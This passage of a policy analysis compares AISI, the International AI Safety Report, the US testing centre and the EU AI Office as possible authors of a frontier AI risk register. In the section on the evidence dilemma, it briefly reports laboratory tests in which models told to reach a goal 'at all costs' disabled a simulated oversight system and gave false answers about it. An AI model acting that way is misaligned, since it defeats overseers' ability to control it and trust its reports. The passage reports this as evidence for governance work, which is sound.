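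Access is harder because Britain has no major AI developer. British law can still apply to foreign companies, however. The Online Safety Act already applies to Google, Meta and Reddit because people in Britain use their services, and REACH applies to importers as well as manufacturers. Parliament could require a developer to submit a model to AISI before selling it in Britain. That would probably work for an ordinary commercial model, since few companies would give up British customers to avoid a test.

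A British statute would not have covered Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. Nor would it cover a model that a company uses only in its American offices. Keeping a model off the British market also gives limited protection, because an attacker in another country could still use it against British networks. A British statute may therefore have the least influence over the models that matter most to a register.

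British law could also require a developer to share a model that the US government forbids it to share. The developer would almost certainly obey the US government, which has already shown it is willing to bar foreigners from using a model altogether. British customers might then get new models late or not at all.

Legal powers to compel companies could reduce the cooperation AISI now gets. Companies let its staff test models with the safeguards off and examine internal monitoring systems, and a law might guarantee less access than that. Companies might also be more guarded with a body that could fine them. Parliament could avoid some of this by giving the powers to a separate regulator and leaving AISI to do the testing, although companies would soon realise that what they told one could reach the other.

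Britain would have more leverage if it acted with other countries. Ten others have set up similar institutes, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and AISI has agreements with Germany and Australia. In November 2026 the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, called for greater international cooperation on testing new models. Delaying a release in a dozen countries at once would hurt a developer much more than delaying it in Britain alone. However, a joint requirement would still need the US government to let American companies comply.

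## The International AI Safety Report as author

The International AI Safety Report relies on published evidence, so developers can't block its work by refusing access to their models, as they can with AISI's testing. For the same reason, nobody can interrupt it in the way the White House interrupted AISI's work in 2026. It also covers frontier risks in much more depth than the American and Chinese lists. However, it can draw only on what developers and researchers have chosen to make public.

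### Who writes and reviews it

The governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, called for the report because they wanted a shared evidence base for decisions about AI. The British government commissioned it and AISI houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The secretariat for the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had nine members from AISI and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

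Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and winner of the Turing Award, chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, most of them from universities, think tanks and non-profit research groups. None listed a frontier developer as their employer. The writers had full discretion over the contents, although the British government owns the copyright.

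Outside specialists review the early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to an Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of companies and civil society. The writers decide which changes to make in response to the comments. Eighteen companies reviewed the second edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese developer was among them, even though the edition discusses Chinese models.

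Company reviewers can correct mistakes about their own products, which helps writers who have no inside knowledge of them. They can also press for gentler wording. The writers are free to refuse, but they may find it hard to judge a company's objection when only the company has the data.

### Which governments support it

Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member of the advisory panel, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The countries include Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, but not the United States. The first edition drew on experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*.

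Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier versions of the second edition but declined to sign the final one. The US Department of Commerce, which had signed the first edition, did not respond when a journalist asked why. The lack of an American signature probably changed the contents little, because the writers could still read American research and American companies still reviewed the draft. It does more damage to the report's standing, because the US government has the most influence over the leading developers.

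The other governments' support for the report is also limited. Panel members gave only technical feedback, and the panel does not endorse any policy. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or the governments that supported it. So although China agreed to send an expert to comment on the draft, it has not agreed that any particular risk is serious.

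### How a finding gets in

The writers read academic papers, company documents and government publications, and summarise what the evidence supports. They do not test models for the report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 220 pages and 1,451 references, and its evidence dates from before December 2025. The writers use AISI's tests as they use anyone else's, once AISI has published them.

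The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk beside every reference that comes from a for-profit AI company or has more than half of its authors from one. Any register could copy this simple practice. Each section on a risk also has passages on what has changed since the previous edition and on gaps in the evidence, which correspond roughly to the date and confidence fields of a register entry.

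The International AI Safety Report expresses confidence in ordinary language. For instance, it describes the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust, and notes "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI adds to biological and chemical risk. Its account of its method does not include a scale for such terms, so readers can tell that it expresses more confidence about deepfakes than about bioweapons, but not how much more.

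### Biological misuse, traced to its sources

The section on biological and chemical risks cites 81 works. Eighteen have the asterisk, and at least 15 of those are from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Developers supply a much larger share of the evidence on what current models can do than of the section's citations as a whole.

| Claim in the section | Works cited | With the asterisk |
|---|---|---|
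| Models can give detailed instructions and troubleshoot laboratory errors | 7 | 5 |
| Developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices | 5 | 5 |
| Scores of the best models have approached or passed those of experts on several tests (a chart) | 4 | 4 |
| A model substantially helped people with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon | 1 | 1 |
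| Earlier studies found little or no such help | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still hold novices back | 3 | 0 |

The fourth claim is the most important for a register because it concerns whether a model helps people do what they couldn't do with the internet alone. The evidence is a trial that Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models in the trial had no relevant safeguards, and the tasks were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones.

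The two earlier studies, one from the research institute RAND and one from OpenAI, found no effect or a small one that was generally not statistically significant. Bengio and colleagues warn that such studies had small samples, may have had unrepresentative participants, and went out of date quickly as models improved. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was helping to pay for another study but had not reported the results.

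The International AI Safety Report could therefore draw on one positive trial from a developer and two negative ones, from another developer and an independent institute. Anthropic's result is fairly believable, because it gave the company a reason to add safeguards that cost money and annoy legitimate users. But a register entry would be much stronger with a second trial from someone who wasn't selling the model. AISI's study of novices writing instructions for recovering a virus would have helped, but AISI published it in December 2025, just after the cut-off.

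Outside researchers could run the virology test on o3 because OpenAI had released the model. That suggests a sensible division of work, in which independent researchers check released models and the public relies on developers for information about unreleased ones. It also means that independent evidence is usually older than what developers report.

Some of the evidence is missing for legal and security reasons rather than because of company secrecy. A full trial of whether AI helps people make a weapon could break national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. Researchers use safe substitutes instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to guess how well the results apply to weapons. They often withhold results that might help an attacker. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, especially on how states use AI. A national body could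 read its own country's classified data, but governments would be very unlikely to share theirs with an international team whose reviewers include nominees from rival states.

The section would fill several fields of a register entry well. It names the hazard, maps the steps of making a biological weapon, shows where AI could help with each, and discusses safeguards inside and outside the models. One outside safeguard, screening orders for synthetic DNA, would work whatever model an attacker used. The section also covers specialised biological tools, where the evidence depends less on the big developers. In one survey of 375 such tools, only 3% had any safeguards. The section does not estimate the probability of an attack or how many people one would kill.

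### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say they aim to help governments with an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks takes time to gather and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm first. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs, made the same point in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

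The dilemma is less severe for a register than for a law, because an author can add a hazard at low confidence and revise the entry later, and nobody has to halt a product in the meantime. It becomes more severe once companies have legal duties that depend on the entries, as they do with Ofcom's risk profiles. The author will then want better evidence before listing a hazard, and so will list it later.

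The International AI Safety Report is not binding, which may be why it can cover hazards at an early stage. It gives loss of control a full section, whereas NIST left it out of its list. The report says AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity, and it presents evidence on each of these three conditions. In laboratory tests, for example, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and gave false answers when asked about it. The report concluded that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, and described expert opinion on the future as divided. This seems a better way to handle a disputed hazard than leaving it out, because readers can see which of the three conditions has changed from one edition to the next.

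The International AI Safety Report attributes the dilemma to immature science and to information that developers keep to themselves, such as the details of their training data. Recent research suggests that removing dangerous material from the data can prevent a model from learning about biological threats. An outsider who doesn't know what a developer removed therefore can't tell whether a model lacks that knowledge or has learned to refuse questions about it. Developers also have the records of how people use their chatbots, and researchers struggle to study effects such as emotional dependence without those records.

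Outsiders can rarely check a secretive AI laboratory by repeating its experiments, as they can in many sciences, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Open-weight models help researchers. Several jurisdictions have also introduced rules on transparency and incident reporting, but in early 2026 the rules were too new for anyone to know how well they worked.

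Even if developers disclosed every test score, a register could still misjudge a model's risks, because developers can't always predict what a new model will do and their tests can miss faults that appear in use. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet they scored about the same as the originals on standard tests.

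### Timetable

The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. The team issued two shorter "Key Updates" between them. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. Bengio described it as a bridge to the next full edition, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. It reported that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025 but that nobody could be sure how well they worked, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

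The writers introduced the updates because they thought the field was moving too fast for one annual report, as they argued in an opinion piece quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). They also work quickly by the standards of official publications. The second edition came out only about two months after its cut-off for evidence, far less time than Ofcom needed to finalise its draft register.

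Parts of the second edition are still out of date. It said that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but failed on longer ones. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could solve AISI's hardest cyber range unaided, so that description no longer fits the best systems. One chart was already out of date when the report was published. It showed how well models could do the tasks needed to copy themselves, using AISI's results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which both already had newer successors.

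A third edition would be due in early 2027 if the team keeps publishing yearly. It is unclear whether another Key Update will come before then.

Governments may also turn to the newer UN panel. It has 40 members from all five UN regions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and it published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. That report covers seven broad areas, from economics to child safety. Bengio's team had already narrowed the second edition of the International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered. The narrower scope makes their report a better model for a frontier register, but a worse one for a register of all the risks AI poses to people.

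### Comparison with the climate panel

The UN panel aims to be the AI counterpart of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*, but the International AI Safety Report already works much like the IPCC. Both bring together experts to assess published research, and neither tells governments which policies to adopt. The IPCC has a defined vocabulary for probability, in which "likely" means at least 66%. Governments also approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown but contributes to an assessment cycle of five to seven years, too slow to be useful for AI. A more important difference is that climate scientists measure temperatures and carbon dioxide with weather stations, satellites and ocean buoys, whose readings an oil company cannot withhold, while Bengio's writers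 get much of their evidence on the newest models from the companies that sell them.

### Criticism and replies

At the India summit in February 2026, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, attacked the idea of basing AI policy on risk. According to Mint, he said that focusing on "safety and speculative risks" protected established companies and kept developing countries out of the AI economy. He did not name the International AI Safety Report, but the British government had planned to showcase it there.

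The second edition already contains a partial reply. It acknowledges the benefits of AI, warns against acting too early and recommends no policies, so the complaint applies better to regulation than to a review of evidence. Not all developing countries agree with Kratsios, either. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power in one of the edition's forewords. However, a list of hazards directs attention towards harm even when it recommends nothing, and a government that dislikes that emphasis can decline to take part.

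Bengio's views may give critics another reason to distrust the report. He has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but other eminent researchers, including Yann LeCun, reject the idea. The senior advisers hold a wider range of opinions. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares Bengio's fears, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic about predictions of catastrophe. The report also sets out both positions on loss of control. This is about as much balance as one could expect on a question experts have not settled.

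Bengio told Transformer that AI could help companies build monopolies and politicians tighten their hold on power, and that these dangers get too little attention. The second edition has no separate section on them, although its passage on tampering with AI models mentions that a small group could gain hidden influence. A government register might cover these dangers even less well, because officials would have to describe their own ministers as a possible source of harm.

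### What it would need to become a register

The report's writers are highly competent, at least at reviewing research, and have more formal independence than civil servants do. They have no privileged access to models. The report is produced quickly for an official document, but slowly compared with the pace of AI development. Its standing depends on its reputation, because no company has to read it and no official has to respond to a new finding.

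Some of this would be easy to change. The writers could give each hazard a permanent entry, update entries separately, and define terms such as "substantial uncertainty". A government could also give the report legal weight without any work from the writers, as Texas did with NIST's list.

Likelihoods would be harder to estimate, but the team has made a start. For the second edition, it worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities, and with the OECD on four scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to much faster progress. Forecasters could use similar methods to estimate the chance of particular harms. Their answers would vary widely, so the writers would have to publish the spread as well as the average. Even a wide range would be more useful than leaving the field blank, if it came from named experts on a stated date.

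Access would remain the main problem. If the writers were asked to test unreleased models, they would face the same pressures as AISI, and developers would probably be even less willing to share secrets with a team that answers to so many countries. The report would therefore work better as the shared first part of a register, covering hazards and paths to harm. National bodies with access to models and intelligence could add the rest.

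## The US testing centre and the White House framework

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American companies, so the US government does not need another country's permission to test the leading models. Congress could require the companies to hand over a model before anyone else sees it, but so far it hasn't. A small centre at NIST tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. In June 2026, an executive order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to design a second voluntary scheme.

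### A small centre without a permanent director

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House announced the order on 29 September in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). FedScoop notes that Congress has never formally authorised the centre. An administration can therefore rename, shrink or move it without a vote.

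The centre tests the safety and capabilities of advanced models. Under its early agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests.

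It does this work with $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Staff have left, and the director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre examines, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may value the tests, but it may also prefer a federal centre it knows to stricter rules from elsewhere.

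The centre gets some of its capacity from a contractor. In February 2025 it announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that their first joint test, DualChem, came out 20 months later. It has 600 chemistry questions, such as how to carry out a synthesis, whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, and their willingness to answer did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

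That last result would be useful in a register's safeguards field. The accuracy scores are less useful because they can't show what a novice could do with the model's answers, though Scale presents DualChem as a way to measure how much a model helps a novice. AISI's study of people writing virus-recovery instructions came closer to measuring that help, because it compared people who had a model with people who didn't.

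### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a scheme that would work roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities through a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether the model crosses the threshold, after consulting other officials.
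3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. They must consult NIST, but the order does not mention the testing centre. The government's specialist AI evaluators therefore have no guaranteed part in its main scheme for evaluating AI, although Reuters has reported that they play a role.

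The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, so officials may have longer before the public gets it. But the order sets no minimum period and does not cover internal deployment. A developer could use a model inside the company for months before asking whether the order covered it. An earlier version had a 90-day window, which the administration shortened after industry objected, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers.

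Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the government kept its existing powers, and officials soon used one. They worried that users could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so they issued an export control directive telling the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone. Two weeks later it restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American organisations. Four days after that, the government lifted the restrictions, except on the use of Mythos by organisations outside the United States.

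That episode makes the scheme less voluntary than it appears, because developers now know that if they refuse to show officials a model, the officials can restrict its sale. It could also make developers less candid. A company that demonstrates a dangerous capability to the NSA might lose its foreign customers, and it has no legal duty to demonstrate anything. A power to inspect models would be much more useful for compiling a register than a power to stop their sale.

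Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official said the agencies had completed the framework by the August deadline, though the administration did not publish it. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear who would do the technical work. Storing sensitive model details in federal systems could also attract attackers.

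### The American AI Security Act

A bill now before Congress would make the tests compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them and before deploying substantially changed versions. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. This information would help officials interpret test scores and could show them faults the developer had already found.

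The NSA would have 30 days for each review, with one possible 30-day extension. A developer could generally deploy the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government did not finish the process in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

| | Early agreements with the centre | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for covered models |
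| Main government body | The centre at NIST | NSA, with other agencies | NSA |
| Subjects | No fixed list in the published summary | Cyber capabilities | Cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Time for tests | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | 30 days, plus one possible extension of 30 |
| Effect on release | None | None | Depends on carrying out NSA recommendations, unless the review is late |

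Letting late reviews lapse is a reasonable rule, because without it an understaffed agency could hold up a product indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer as saying the bill "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation". But the rule makes the quality of the safety check depend on how many people the NSA can spare. OpenAI and Anthropic alone released at least five models in September 2026, and if all had been covered, most of the reviews would have overlapped. Europe's chemicals law has the opposite default, keeping a substance off the market until its maker has registered it.

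The bill would give a register's author much better information about models nearing release to customers. It would not cover a model kept inside the company, because the duty begins with release or deployment. But if the Commerce Department defined deployment to include a developer's own use, the bill would close the largest gap in the American arrangements.

### Prospects after the midterm elections

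Gottheimer announced the bill on 18 September but did not introduce it until a week after the elections that gave the Democrats both houses of Congress. By 17 November it had gone to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence, and it seems to have got no further by early December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, in early January, so its supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

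The new Congress may be more receptive. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to help write AI legislation. But Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and far too few in either house to override a presidential veto. A compulsory review would need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

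In June Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a competing draft, the Great American AI Act, which would put the NIST centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for it. That is ten times the centre's present budget and a little more than AISI's. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the centre would also certify independent bodies to audit whether developers met the bill's transparency requirements. Trahan has since been reworking a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without Obernolte. The June draft would suit a register better than Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, because it would pay for a civilian body to monitor AI progress continuously, while Gottheimer's bill would produce separate decisions about products.

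### Two studies of AI risk

In November the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The statement, as reported, included no deadline or terms of reference, and the report seems not to have appeared by early December. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's chief AI adviser until earlier in the year, is a member of the president's technology advisory council, which is apparently the same body. He knows the industry well, but readers would want to know about his investments before relying on the council's view of AI risks.

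On 4 October Trump announced a second study, to be carried out by a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its findings are due in early 2027, according to 24 Chasa's *Белият дом дава 120 дни на специалисти да докладват за рисковете*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. According to Lebanon24's *البيت الأبيض يتحرك... فريق جديد لمواجهة مخاطر الذكاء الفائق*, which cites the same report, the force will work with technology companies to identify the most important risks and will examine how the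 government learns of cyber-attacks and of incidents in which someone gets round a model's restrictions.

Either study could supply the first edition of an American hazard list, and the force's members have access to intelligence that NIST's working group never had. Neither study appears to include arrangements for revising the list. The centre at NIST would be an obvious body to maintain it, but on its current budget it would have to give up some of its testing.

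### Moving the centre towards the White House

The centre's position is uncertain. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former officials told Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts probably describe the same change, though neither makes clear whether anyone has moved.

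A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to decisions on AI. The restrictions on Anthropic in June support this argument. When Amazon raised concerns about Mythos, it reportedly dealt with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing. Officials should consult the testers when deciding whether to take a product away from its users, and a centre that sits in the Commerce Department and has no permanent director is easy to leave out. Others think the move could also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

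Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The two proposed managers give them some grounds for concern. Kratsios publicly attacked AI policy based on "speculative risks" in February, and Cairncross's office asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter, an area where officials have broad discretion and explain little. He worries that consumer protection, privacy and civil rights will get less attention.

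Both sides have a point, but they want the centre to do different jobs. Being close to the president helps if the centre's job is to advise him in a crisis. But a register also has to persuade people who distrust the president, including foreign governments and the companies' competitors, and they would trust every reassuring entry less if the centre reported to the White House. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same difficulty when it tried to both promote nuclear power and assess its dangers. The Commerce Department isn't fully independent either, since the president can dismiss its secretary and it exists partly to help American business. A statute that gave the director a fixed term and the centre a duty to publish would probably do more for the centre's independence than keeping it in the Commerce Department.

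The NSA's role creates another conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The NSA is also a likely user of the models it assesses. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the best frontier models widely available to their own staff. If the NSA wants to use a powerful hacking model itself, it may have reasons to keep its test results secret, even if they are accurate.

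The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors and that the agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. That would help them resist pressure from industry more than pressure from the government, because the Defense Department would choose the assessors and already pays them.

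### Applying the five tests

The United States could easily get better access than Britain, because most of the leading developers are based there and officials could enforce a legal duty on them without persuading an ally. For now, officials rely on companies to volunteer access, and the order gives them no right to see what a company runs internally. Gottheimer's bill would solve the first problem and possibly part of the second.

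Competence is harder to legislate for. The NSA has great expertise in computer intrusion and, unlike AISI, could combine test results with its own intelligence about attackers, but it isn't an obvious choice for biology or chemistry tests. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That may be true, but the centre at NIST is short of capacity too. A 30-day limit makes preparation especially important. AISI's hardest cyber range took months to build, yet GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved it within a day. A month is therefore plenty of time to run existing tests, but officials will rarely be able to design a good test for an unfamiliar capability before the deadline.

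The American arrangements are strongest, in principle, at keeping a register up to date. Officials would examine each covered model before most customers had it, so a register entry could be ready on the day of release. The centre's recent record is less encouraging, because it stopped publishing evaluations when models were improving fastest.

The centre has little standing of its own, and no company has to act on its findings. Associated Press contrasts it with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. The president's voluntary accord with the technology companies could weaken the centre's position further by encouraging them to commission their own audits. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asks what role that leaves for government testing. One answer is that a public body can compare companies, which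 an auditor working for a single company cannot do.

The narrow remit may be the most serious limit on a register, because more money alone would not widen it. The order covers cyber capabilities, and the bill adds chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Neither list includes bias, privacy, persuasion or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, towards security against external threats such as cyber-attacks.

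An AI agent's abilities are hard to separate from its unprompted behaviour. A benchmark can show that a model is able to break into a network, but a risk register also needs to record how often it does so without being asked. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older tests of flight-booking agents checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass despite making a huge mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. There is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, and neither the order nor the bill, as reported, calls for one.

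## The European AI Office and its legal powers

The European Union can already compel frontier AI developers to cooperate, a power that Britain and the United States have only debated. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents from developers and test their models, and the Commission can fine companies that refuse. Developers' duties under the EU AI Act began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

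### Duties and powers in the AI Act

The strictest rules cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The AI Office may therefore learn of a model before training has finished, and no other candidate to write the register has a legal right to know so early.

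Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, including by deliberately attacking them to find faults. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and their hardware from theft and intrusion. The Act gives the authorities several ways to check whether they comply.

| Article | What it provides |
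|---|---|
| 90 | A scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level |
| 91 | The Commission can request a developer's documentation and other information |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, using its own staff or independent experts |
| 93 | The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
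| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 78 | Officials and experts must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

Article 101 of the AI Act caps the fine for refusing information or access at 3% of turnover, the same ceiling as for other breaches. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* also gives 3%, but *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives 1% for these refusals.

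The purposes each power can serve are a bigger obstacle to a register. The Commission can demand extra information only if it needs it to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). Officials could not request information just to fill gaps in a register. The power to evaluate models is wider. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model either because the developer's documents leave its compliance in doubt or "to investigate systemic risks at Union level". The second ground does not require a suspected breach, though the AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

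The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials evaluating a model ask for its source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the machines that run it. They can also ask to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs, and to have every level of access that the developer's employees have. An evaluator with the weights could retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, which AISI often could not do.

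The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would record the tests. That should make it harder for a company to learn the questions and train its next model to answer them. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

### The Code of Practice and its four risks

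The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to Christoph. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and can expect more requests for information.

The Commission appointed independent experts with backgrounds in industry, academia and policy to lead the drafting. They spent nine months on the safety and security chapter, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. NIST spent about as long on its American list. Three working groups covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, and the experts revised each draft after comments from interested parties.

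A signatory must always assess four risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, such as a model helping someone make a weapon;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model;
- cyber offence, such as automated attacks on computer networks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

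This is a list of hazards without likelihoods, and it covers more than the American executive order does. Later events have supported it fairly well. The Next Web quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, who saw the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents as a warning about two of the four risks.

The choice of four risks was contentious. Early drafts also included violations of fundamental rights, but the third draft moved these to a second group, which developers need to assess only if they find that their model poses such a risk. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters explained that developers cannot know all the ways other companies will use a model. That argument is reasonable for a biased recruitment tool that someone else built. However, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental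 rights straight after the other four, as though all five had the same status.

Signatories also have to look for risks beyond the four. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. Signatories then examine the model's abilities, tendencies and possible uses, and decide which of the listed risks are systemic. These additional risks resemble Ofcom's "non-designated" category for children.

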